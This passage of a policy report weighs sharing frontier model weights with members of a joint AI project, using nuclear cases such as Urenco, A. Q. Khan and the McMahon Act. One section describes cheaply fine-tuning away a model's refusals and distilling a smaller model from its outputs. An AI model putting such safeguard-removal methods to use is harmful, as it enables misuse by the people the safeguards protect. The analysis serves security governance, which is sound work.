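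The test made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run site. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But attacks this cheap would make it easier for a small group to try all nine sites instead of just the weakest. If better tools doubled the yearly risk at each site from 2% to 4%, the combined risk for nine sites would rise from 17% to 31%. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws before attackers do, though each site would have to do so promptly.

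### Allies, companies and Klaus Fuchs

Belfield ranked an allied project second of three for security, below a purely national project and above one run by a private company. A government can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks. A company finds this harder, partly because American law forbids it to discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to. An allied project involves more people and governments that a spy could exploit than a national one does. The ranking is Belfield's judgement and is not based on measurements, and he does not claim to settle the debate.

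Belfield is confident in allies because the United States already shares some of its most sensitive secrets with them. It exchanges military intelligence and develops technology with its NATO allies, and with Australia and Britain under the AUKUS defence pact. It shares even more with the other Five Eyes countries. All of these allies have satisfied Washington that they can protect secrets.

That record is good evidence that allied governments can vet people and run secure buildings, but weaker evidence for sending them the weights. An intelligence agency can share a report without revealing the source, and if the report leaks, it can share less next time. A stolen copy of the weights gives away the whole model at once. Belfield's ranking also assumes American clusters under American guard, so it does not cover his own option of sending the weights to licensed national bodies.

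Anyone who distrusts allies can point to Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield considers perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a German who fled the Nazis, became a British citizen and joined the American atomic bomb project with other scientists from Britain.

A rule based on nationality would have been a poor defence. Fuchs would have passed a test that admitted citizens of allied countries. A test that admitted only Americans would have excluded him, but not the American citizens who spied for the Soviet Union, among them the Rosenbergs and the Greenglasses. Vetting seems to have been the bigger failure in his case, because he had been a Communist in Germany before he fled, and a thorough check could have identified him as a risk. Such a check would be less useful against somebody who had no such past or whose loyalties changed afterwards.

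If each member of an AI project vetted its own staff and the others accepted the result, a spy would need to pass only the most lenient check. A shared vetting office would prevent this, but members would have to let foreigners examine their citizens' finances and families. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and think that governments may have to help. They also want two people to authorise any critical operation on the weights, which protects against a spy whom the vetting has missed.

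The Fuchs case is weak evidence against extra sites, because he worked at the project's own laboratory. Central custody with an international staff would carry the same risk of insider spying. A spy today could not memorise a terabyte of weights, but could still take the methods, much as A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these techniques. Guarding the weights at one site therefore does not protect the methods if researchers from nine countries can see everything else.

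### A standard to meet before delivery

The project could refuse to deliver weights to any site that has not passed an inspection. In the example with one careless site, the total risk would fall from 32% to 17% if that member improved its site, or to 15% if the site failed the inspection and the member used the model remotely instead. An inspection standard limits the risk from the worst site, but each additional site still adds some risk.

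The inspection has to come before delivery, when a government that wants a copy still has a strong reason to install the required equipment and admit the inspectors. After delivery, the project can only threaten to withhold the next version.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a common standard of 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, that an organisation could introduce in stages within six to twelve months. Most founding members could probably do this. But SL3 is designed to protect against criminals and insiders, so nine certified sites would still be vulnerable to the states most likely to want a frontier model.

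The draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims much higher, and it would make national copies expensive. Every facility on the protected network, including remote offices, would have to meet all the requirements. Each isolated area with readable weights would have to lie within a single facility, and large transfers between such areas would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a leading state. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on buildings and hardware because those take years to plan. A member that waited until 2028 to request its own copy would probably be too late to have a suitable site by 2029.

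A treaty could require stronger security for more dangerous models. An older model might go to any site at SL3, while the newest would stay with the project until a member's site reached SL4 or SL5. This would also give members a reason to improve security at their sites.

A host that set the security test but did not want to share the weights could require slightly more than its partners could build. The founders could guard against this by appointing an outside inspectorate and applying the same test to the project's own site. If the project took over the systems of a company now at or just below SL3, it could not honestly refuse a partner for failing to reach SL4.

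Each site would need continuing inspection, because staff leave and software ages. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Auditors from a joint project could do the same at each member's site. They would notice a careless operator, but a government could still deliberately leak the weights without their knowledge.

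Better hardware could lower the risk at every site. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside and connect to the outside only through a very narrow interface. Unlike current confidential computing, it would be designed to withstand sustained attacks by states. If it worked, a supervised copy would be much less dangerous. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues recommended developing similar devices, but the module was still only a proposal in July 2026.

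### What a thief gains when rivals are close behind

The harm from a theft depends on how soon the thief could have had a similar model anyway. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, predicted in the summer of 2026 that China would have an equivalent of Mythos by early 2027. That would be within a year of Anthropic's preview of Mythos.

Suppose a rival state is nine months behind. Stealing the model on the day of release would gain it nine months, but stealing it six months later would gain it only three. If thefts happen on the day of release, the 2% risk at one site would shorten the members' lead by an average of about five days a year, and the 17% risk at nine sites would shorten it by about six weeks.

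The project could therefore reduce the security lost with each extra site by delivering national copies late. If members received each version nine months after its release, a rival that stole a copy from one of their sites would learn little it did not already know. Members would still have an older model to fall back on.

Theft can do harm even when the lag is short. A thief that can steal one version may be able to steal the next, which would let it keep up without paying for training. It could use the chips it saved to run the model or to develop its own. It could also study the model undisturbed for weaknesses and exploit them against the ministries that rely on it.

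Nine months could also matter much more in the future than they do today. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. If that laboratory's model speeds up the development of its successors, a rival that steals it may gain far more than the time it took to train.

Criminals and terrorists cannot train a frontier model, so their alternative to theft is a model with published weights. Security researcher Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The best published models still trail the leading closed ones, so a delay long enough to make a theft useless to China could be too short to make it useless to a terrorist group.

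## How shared technology reaches national programmes

Partners can lose control of a shared technology even if no outsider steals it. A member can divert what it received to a forbidden use, an insider can take it to a third state, or a member can learn enough from the project to build its own version. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany faced all three risks in 1970, when they agreed to share the gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

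### What the Almelo partners shared

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, and power reactors need 3–6%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, so the heavier atoms collect at the wall and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant repeats this step in a long series of machines, and with more repetitions the same machines can produce uranium for weapons.

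Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each made progress with gas centrifuges for enriching uranium before they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal stake in the joint companies that became the enrichment firm Urenco. The partners would license their existing centrifuge rights to the companies free of charge. The companies would own the results of joint research and license them, also free, for work within the partnership. Experts from the three countries would judge how much each country's earlier inventions had contributed to the first joint plant, and the companies would pay royalties accordingly.

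A partner could not use the information it received for anything else unless the others agreed. All three promised that the technology would not help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, including West Germany and the Netherlands. Britain already had the bomb, but the partners also promised that the joint companies would not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. To check these promises, the treaty relied on inspections by Euratom, the European atomic energy community, British accounting rules, and any agreements the partners made with the IAEA.

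A committee with one representative from each government supervised the partnership and made every decision unanimously. Each country's own agency handled the everyday protection of secrets under its own rules, which had to meet an agreed minimum, so the safety of German designs in a Dutch office depended on Dutch security. Only the country where a leak occurred could investigate and prosecute it.

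### Khan's sixteen days with the German designs

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that Khan visited the Almelo plant within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent.

Khan was not a citizen of any partner country, so his access should have required approval from all three governments. *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, reports that a security officer did not inform the joint committee and later had to retire as a result. The file is inconsistent about Khan's clearance. According to one passage, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, the lowest grade, and worked on secret documents because of a misunderstanding. According to another, he was cleared for secret material.

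India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked Khan to translate two advanced German centrifuge designs, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. His employers also let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation. He carried a writing pad around the production area and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The partnership created this opening, since the Dutch partner needed a translation only because West Germany had shared its designs.

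Accounts differ on how early the Dutch could have known that Khan was spying. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he was hired because he asked about matters outside his own work. According to the British file, there were no grounds for suspicion before 1975. Khan's colleague Frits Veerman told the Dutch security service that Khan was spying for Pakistan. SP's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) claims that the service already knew, but SP is a political party attacking the ministers of the time.

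FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work in October 1975, after he reportedly asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in a 2005 radio interview that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so it could follow him (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Laufer's chronology, published a month later, mentions two such requests but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

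The treaty required a government that reasonably suspected a leak to inform its partners without delay, but that meant reporting its own failure. *The Khan Affair* dates the discovery of the case's seriousness to 1979. Until then Khan could still travel to the Netherlands, and he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, sometimes through intermediaries. In July 1978 an anonymous source told a British member of parliament about a shipment to Pakistan of inverters, which control centrifuge motors. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says a Dutch parliamentary commission found in January 1980 that security had been lax and that Khan had smuggled out blueprints. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the working group behind the more cautious official Dutch report could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately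 kept secret data or passed it on.

A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

*The Khan Affair* describes how officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could see the centrifuge designs, although vetting was not meant to stop the spread of nuclear technology. Nobody reassessed Khan after India's nuclear test gave him a new motive. A joint AI project with staff from many countries would likewise have to repeat its security checks whenever a war or a change of government altered their loyalties.

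### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan began ordering centrifuge parts in Europe in August 1975, four months before Khan's return. He got his own laboratory in July 1976. The laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, using the P-1, a centrifuge adapted from the German G-1. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s and held its first nuclear tests in May 1998.

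When the laboratory moved to a faster model, the P-2, Khan had surplus P-1 parts to sell. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Iraq, whose agents also stole Urenco's technology, seems to have turned down an offer from Khan in 1990 because it suspected a trap. Libya received 20 complete P-1 machines and parts for 200 more, ordered parts for 10,000 P-2s, and acquired bomb blueprints. It reportedly paid over $100 million. The dealings with North Korea are the least certain. Khan made at least 13 trips there and may have traded centrifuge technology for help with missiles.

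From 1987, Khan's laboratory also published technical papers containing details that American or European governments would normally have classified. The Almelo partners could not control what a third state sold or published.

In October 2003 authorities intercepted a German ship on its way to Libya with parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. In January 2004 Dutch officials told their parliament that the technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea, the first public confirmation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Khan confessed on television the following month and received a pardon. Pakistan's government maintains he acted without its knowledge.

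### Machines without the knowledge

The Almelo governments responded by tightening their security. When other countries wanted Urenco's centrifuges, the governments turned to black-box supply, in which the recipient gets working machines but does not learn how to make them. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes how this works. A 1992 treaty with the United States allowed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010. A 2005 treaty, signed in Cardiff, brought in France, which wanted to replace the Eurodif plant. Urenco transferred its knowledge to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owned equally by Urenco and the French firm Areva. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, and its two owners run them without access to the technology inside.

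French senator Xavier Pintat's *Coopération dans le domaine de la technologie de la centrifugation* (2005) explains that Areva receives an operating licence, not a transfer of technology, and that ETC remains the sole owner. The Cardiff treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), forbids giving anyone access to classified information merely because they own shares. An AI project could similarly give members votes and revenue without letting them see the weights. Although France already had nuclear weapons, it promised not to use the centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and it accepted IAEA safeguards at any plant that used them.

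In 2011 the UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012) extended similar conditions to more plants in the United States and limited the transfer of the technology to third parties.

Even when technology is supplied as a black box, a few people on the receiving side may see its design. Hibbs and Rengifo report that a few people at the US nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary received classified design information because the regulator had to be sure that the enrichment plant was safe. An AI project would face the same problem with safety testers, who often need to see more of a model than its answers.

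Black-box supply makes it harder for a recipient to build its own centrifuges and reduces the number of people who could sell the design. It does not stop a government from seizing a plant and using the machines to make bomb material, so the treaties also rely on promises and inspection. It might not have stopped Khan either, because he worked for a contractor on the design side, and some of the people involved in making a machine always have to know how it works.

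### Why no partner built a bomb

None of the three Almelo partners built a bomb with the shared centrifuges. Britain had nuclear weapons before it signed, and West Germany and the Netherlands never made any. The treaty may have helped, because a partner that broke it would have risked its fuel supply and its share of a profitable company. Inspection made secret diversion at a declared plant harder. West Germany and the Netherlands also had American nuclear protection through NATO, so they had less need for their own bomb. All three influences were present throughout, so this case alone cannot show which mattered most.

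Research on other countries gives some reason to favour the alliance. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic one without foreign help. He also considers a secret programme extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. If so many states could build centrifuges, those that did not build bombs must mostly have held back for other reasons. MIT News' *3 questions Scott Kemp rethinking nuclear security efforts* reports that he wants governments to pay more attention to the security threats and the desire for status that make states seek a bomb.

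Kemp's findings also suggest that Pakistan could have reached the same result without Khan's theft, and that the theft saved it time, though it is harder to know how much. Treaties may matter more than Kemp's argument implies, because a government that has promised its allies not to build a bomb faces worse political consequences if it does.

The partners' restraint is weaker evidence of how members of an AI project would behave. West Germany and the Netherlands had worked on centrifuges before the treaty, so sharing did not create their ability to make weapons material. Most members of an AI project would receive a model they could not have trained alone, so the temptation to misuse it would begin when they received it.

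### What a government could do with a copy

A government with a full copy could quickly train away the model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and that techniques meant to prevent this are still inadequate. It also describes a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues in which ten specially designed examples were enough, at a cost of less than 20 cents. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safeguards while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. For example, a justice ministry that trained its copy on case law might not notice that the model had also become more willing to help criminals.

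Both publications predate the newest models, whose developers may have found better defences. If the project has kept dangerous material out of the training data, retraining the model to remove its refusals will not supply the missing knowledge, and the government would have to teach it to the model.

Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of a model with published weights and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Central custody would therefore carry some of the same risk if members could fine-tune the model remotely. The operator could at least test each altered version and withdraw it, which would not be possible if members held full copies.

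A limit on computing power would not catch this kind of retraining. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so ten passes through 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with a trillion weights. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval above 10²⁷ operations, and this retraining would use six billionths of that amount. Gomes criticises EU rules for a similar gap, since they impose new duties on whoever modifies a model only if the modification is significant.

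A government could also use the model's answers to train a smaller one. If it generated a trillion tokens of text and trained a model with 70 billion weights on them, generating the text would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the training about 4 × 10²³. The total is about 0.25% of Forethought's limit, and 10,000 H100s working at the speed assumed earlier could do it in about nine days.

A member with the weights can train a smaller model on text generated by the original. It can generate the text on its own machines, where no outside operator counts its requests. It can also record the probability the original model gives to every possible next token, which trains the smaller model better than the finished text does. The smaller model would be weaker but cheaper to run, and it would contain none of the original weights. The member could therefore claim that the project's rules on weights did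 not apply to the smaller model, much as Pakistan could call the P-1 centrifuge its own machine.

Adapting the model for the armed forces or the police would require some expertise and suitable data, such as intercepted messages or case files. A contract that forbids such uses is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's published models although the licence prohibited it. Unlike Meta, a joint project would know which governments held its weights, and it could punish a member it caught breaking the contract, but it would rarely catch one that ran the model on a classified network.

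A member with its own AI laboratory could use the model to write training software, plan experiments and prepare data for a rival model. Inspectors would find this hard to prove, because most of it looks like ordinary programming. The weights and the software that runs them also reveal the number and size of the model's layers, though not the training data or the experiments that failed. Members that already had researchers and chips would gain the most from using the model to develop a rival, while a small member without either would gain little.

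### Years of industrial work or a few dozen chips

Even with blueprints, a list of suppliers and Khan himself, Pakistan took nearly 28 months after his return to enrich any uranium, and about ten years to make enough for a weapon. A stolen trillion-weight model could run the same day on about 25 H100s. The theft could also be quicker, since an insider with access to readable weights could copy them in under half an hour over a fast connection, whereas Khan worked at FDO for more than three years.

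Pakistan's slow progress gave other governments time to respond, but did not ensure that they would. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December made Pakistan a valuable partner, and no serious sanctions followed.

A centrifuge programme also has to buy and ship many parts and materials. Pakistan's programme bought 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan's network ordered 25,000 aluminium components from a Malaysian factory during its dealings with Libya. Other governments could notice such purchases and sometimes intercept the shipments, whereas a state could sell copied weights without a factory or ship.

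Chips are the part of an AI programme that other states can still detect and block. Gomes cites a count that found only 30 countries hosting public cloud data centres with AI chips. Smugglers can evade export controls, but only on a limited scale. He reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is 4,000 chips, enough to run 160 copies of a trillion-weight model. Under the earlier estimate, a country of 50 million people would need about twenty times as many. Chip controls could therefore stop a state from serving the model to its whole population or training a successor, but could not stop it from running the model for its intelligence service.

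Scarce chips also give less protection over time. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Model weights lose much of their value within a few years, unlike centrifuge designs, which stayed valuable for decades. In 2000, Libya was still buying centrifuges based on 1970s designs. But a model that could help with a biological weapon would remain dangerous however old it was.

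Black-box supply is a limited guide for an AI project because stolen weights quickly become usable. The closest AI equivalent to a sealed centrifuge is a supervised copy of the weights. An engineer who opens a sealed centrifuge gets a design that still requires a factory, skilled workers and years of testing. If the same engineer breaks the lock on a supervised copy, the government has the finished model. The lock would have to be much stronger than the centrifuge's seal to give the other members the same protection.

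The Almelo treaty offers a more useful model for research that members might start at home. It required a partner that wanted to start its own commercial centrifuge research to offer the programme to the joint companies first. If they did not accept within four months, the partner could go ahead alone. An AI project could adopt the same rule for national training runs. The rule would reveal members' open ambitions early but would not detect secret programmes.

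## What Britain and Europe did when partners refused them technology

A project that refuses to give members copies of the weights avoids the kind of leak that followed the Almelo treaty, but a member that is refused may build its own model outside the project's rules. Britain built an atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing their joint wartime research. European governments built the Ariane rocket after the United States restricted what two of them could do with satellites launched on American rockets. Both programmes had supporters before the refusals, so it is hard to say how much the refusals contributed.

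### Wartime promises

In 1941 Britain was ahead in atomic research. The Maud report, a study by British scientists, predicted that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. According to Brown's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, a year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset".

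Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required the other's consent before either used it against anyone else or passed information to a third party. Members of a joint policy committee and their advisers were to have "complete interchange of information and ideas", and researchers were to share results with colleagues in the same field.

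The promise was much weaker for the design and operation of large plants, the knowledge Britain would need most if it wanted to make bombs itself. On those subjects, the two sides would exchange only what helped to finish the project quickly. The agreement also let the president decide Britain's share of any commercial advantage after the war.

Roosevelt and Churchill went further in a second document, agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. Full military and commercial collaboration was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Few people knew about the agreement. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

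### How the sharing stopped

When the war ended, the Americans told Britain that they would stop supplying information until the two governments made new arrangements. Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington and signed a memorandum with President Truman and the Canadian prime minister in November 1945. It called for "full and effective cooperation", which Attlee and Truman understood differently.

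Truman describes his quarrel with Attlee over atomic information in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract from his memoirs. Until the United Nations could control atomic energy, Britain wanted either a supply of atomic weapons or the data to start making its own. Attlee argued in April 1946 that full cooperation meant at least a full exchange of information. Truman replied that nobody had told him the memorandum he had signed covered help with building atomic plants, and that he would not have signed it if they had.

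The American negotiators had other reasons to refuse. Arneson explains in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, that they expected to have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, where they were trying to negotiate international control of atomic energy. Britain's national programme was another reason. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, and the Americans doubted that they should help a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

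On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred American officials from passing atomic secrets to any other country, including Britain. Churchill later told Parliament that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement in 1952, and that McMahon had said there would have been no such act if the senators had seen it (Hansard, 1954).

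Churchill was defending himself in a bitter debate, and McMahon had died by then. But McMahon had also said publicly that his committee did not know the terms when it wrote the law. Secrecy on the British side was almost as strict. A week later, in an exchange recorded in Hansard, Attlee recalled that the War Cabinet had known there was an agreement but had not known its terms.

Congress's ignorance was only part of the explanation, because Truman had refused to share plant designs more than three months before he signed the act. His letter to Attlee in April 1946 contradicts Attlee's 1954 statement to the Commons that Truman's government had been fully prepared to honour the agreements until the Senate prevented it. Once the act had passed, American officials could simply cite it when the British complained. Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary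 of State*, reported telling Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin that the law prohibited a full exchange, after Bevin complained that Washington had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements.

### What Britain got for its uranium

Britain still had uranium that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, although Britain could use little of its share. British stocks grew to about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme ran short, and in November 1947 the US government decided to reopen negotiations.

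According to Lovett's *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), the British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of their ore stockpile. They gave way after the Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if the US bomb programme slowed down. The United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, plus 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain and most of the British stockpile.

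Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed. Lovett told Congress that the United States would learn more than it shared. The deal replaced the Quebec Agreement, so it ended the president's say over Britain's commercial share, as London had wanted. But it did not give Britain the help with weapons that Attlee had asked for.

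Britain gave way even though it held ore that the United States badly needed, so a partner that is refused technology may gain less than it expects from controlling a scarce input. The Netherlands or South Korea might face similar pressure if it threatened to withhold chips or equipment from an AI project's host.

### Whether Britain would have built the bomb anyway

The McMahon Act cannot have started the British programme. A British Academy chronology records that a small committee of ministers approved a plutonium reactor on 18 December 1945, more than seven months before Truman signed the act. But the Americans had already stopped supplying information by that December, so their refusal might have influenced the decision.

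Ministers also had reasons that had little to do with American behaviour. Attlee told them in 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. According to openDemocracy, the two main motives were fear of Stalin, before NATO existed, and the wish to remain a leading power. William Penney, who led the British bomb project, said in 1951 that making an atomic bomb was the test of a first-class power. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, traced the decision to a general belief that a great power must have such a weapon, rather than to an immediate military threat.

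On 25 October 1946, two senior ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued that Britain could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a plant to produce uranium-235. Bevin insisted that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history blog, traces the quotation to Michael Perrin, an official who repeated it on television in 1982.

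Perrin also recalled Bevin saying that no future British foreign secretary should be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. Perrin's memory may not have been exact after 36 years, but if it was right, resentment of the Americans helped Bevin overcome an objection about money. On 8 January 1947, a group of ministers that excluded both Dalton and Cripps formally decided to build the bomb.

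Britain's request for either weapons or data suggests that it might have accepted American bombs instead of building its own, at least for a time. The two governments negotiated again in autumn 1949, but the talks failed, so nobody learned whether a bargain would have held. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official American history, links the failure to the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1950.

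Britain would very probably have built a bomb even if the United States had not refused to share its nuclear technology. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* observes that every British government so far has wanted to acquire, keep or renew the country's nuclear status. That includes governments in office after the Americans had resumed sharing, when Britain could have relied on American weapons instead. The refusal made the work slower and more expensive, and gave its supporters a better argument for funding it.

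### A reward for carrying on alone

Britain's national programme was easier because Penney and other British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of what they had learned there. In the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), Attlee acknowledges in May 1946 that much of Britain's information came partly from American and Canadian sources. He thought this obliged Britain to act in agreement with both countries when it used the information.

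Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia's west coast in October 1952, seven years after the first American test. By then the United States was about to test a hydrogen device, and Britain was again excluded from the work. Churchill told the Commons that the first authoritative account of that explosion's effects came fifteen months after it, in a congressman's speech in Chicago. As late as April 1954 the two countries had no agreement to exchange information on designing or producing atomic weapons.

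Britain developed hydrogen bombs and tested them in the Pacific in 1957 and 1958. An essay published by the British Academy dates the change in American policy to 1958, after those tests had shown what British scientists could do. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the American government keener to work with its allies. In July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange information on nuclear weapon design.

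Congress had to change the law first. It allowed the most sensitive sharing only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Britain thus benefited from having developed its own weapons despite a US policy meant to limit the number of nuclear powers.

France had no comparable arrangement and tested its first bomb in 1960. The same British Academy essay estimates that French nuclear forces almost always cost several times as much as Britain's. Some of that difference reflects France's preference for building its own missiles and submarines, so it cannot all be attributed to the American refusal. French governments continued despite the much higher cost.

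### Symphonie and Ariane

In the second case, the United States was willing to launch European satellites, but only for certain uses. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, and planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European governments were developing together. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments abandoned it in 1973.

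The French and Germans turned to the United States, which agreed to launch the Symphonie satellites only as an experiment, so their owners could not sell telephone or television links through them. The satellites flew on American Delta rockets in December 1974 and August 1975, and they worked.

The condition protected Intelsat's global satellite network. In September 1965, the White House had directed American agencies to withhold help that might encourage communications satellite systems outside that network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the original agreements ruled out regional systems. The United States wanted to keep that rule, but the permanent agreements that took effect in February 1973 included a procedure for setting up separate systems.

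Europeans had little bargaining power in the first negotiations. They considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. A rocket of their own would make a similar threat believable in the next negotiations.

In July 1973 European ministers agreed to develop the launcher that became Ariane. Supporters could cite Symphonie as proof that an American launch might come with unacceptable conditions. The United States had already softened its policy in October 1972, when it offered to launch other countries' satellites on broader terms, although it still looked to Intelsat's recommendation for international communications satellites. The ministers were therefore responding more to remaining uncertainty than to a complete refusal.

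France also had ambitions in space before the dispute. It had put a satellite into orbit on its own Diamant rocket in 1965, and it wanted to keep the engineers and factories that made rockets and missiles. Although both Symphonie partners had faced the same American condition, France paid more than 60% of Ariane's development cost, while West Germany paid about 20% and put more of its effort into Spacelab, a laboratory for the American space shuttle.

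If the refusal alone had caused Ariane, both countries should have been about equally eager to build it. It seems more likely that France already wanted a launcher and that Symphonie helped it persuade the others. That help still mattered because France was asking its partners to pay for another rocket just as they were giving up on Europa.

Ariane first flew in December 1979. Forethought notes that regional networks, including the European operator Eutelsat, were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. In October 1983 an Ariane rocket launched an Intelsat satellite. The restriction delayed a European communications system, but it also strengthened the case for a rocket that took business from American launchers.

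### When a national programme becomes worth its cost

If b is the value to a member of having its own model, a the value of the access it gets from the joint project, and c the cost of building alone, a government that weighs only these will build when b − a > c. A refusal changes the gain from building, b − a, and earlier participation changes c.

Suppose a national model would be worth $100 billion to a member over several years and would cost $50 billion to build alone. Remote access gives equally good answers but is worth $80 billion, because the partners might end the service. While the member has access, its own model would add only $20 billion in value, less than the cost of building it, so the member stays with the project. If the partners cut it off, its own model would add the full $100 billion, so the member builds one.

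If the member's researchers have spent years inside the project and know which experiments failed, the cost of building its own model might fall to $15 billion. The member would then have a reason to build even while its access continues. A full copy worth $95 billion would reduce the gain from building to $5 billion and remove that reason, but only because the member would already have a model it could use and alter freely.

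The figures are invented, but they illustrate the difference between refusing a member a copy of the weights and refusing it access to the model. Under central custody, a member still gets the model's answers. The United States gave Britain neither weapons nor the means to make them, so the British case is a better guide to what a member might do after a cut-off than to what it would do if the project only kept the weights. Symphonie is a closer parallel to central custody, because Europeans got the launches but were not free to use the satellites as they wished. A project that restricted what members could do with its model might provoke a similar reaction even if it never interrupted service.

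A country is most likely to create a rival when it teaches a partner how a technology works and then shuts that partner out. The United States did this to Britain, although Britain's own determination mattered too. An AI project could avoid this by keeping national staff away from the training methods, which would make membership less attractive, or by making its promises of access credible enough that members have little to gain from leaving.

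### Whether members could afford to respond today

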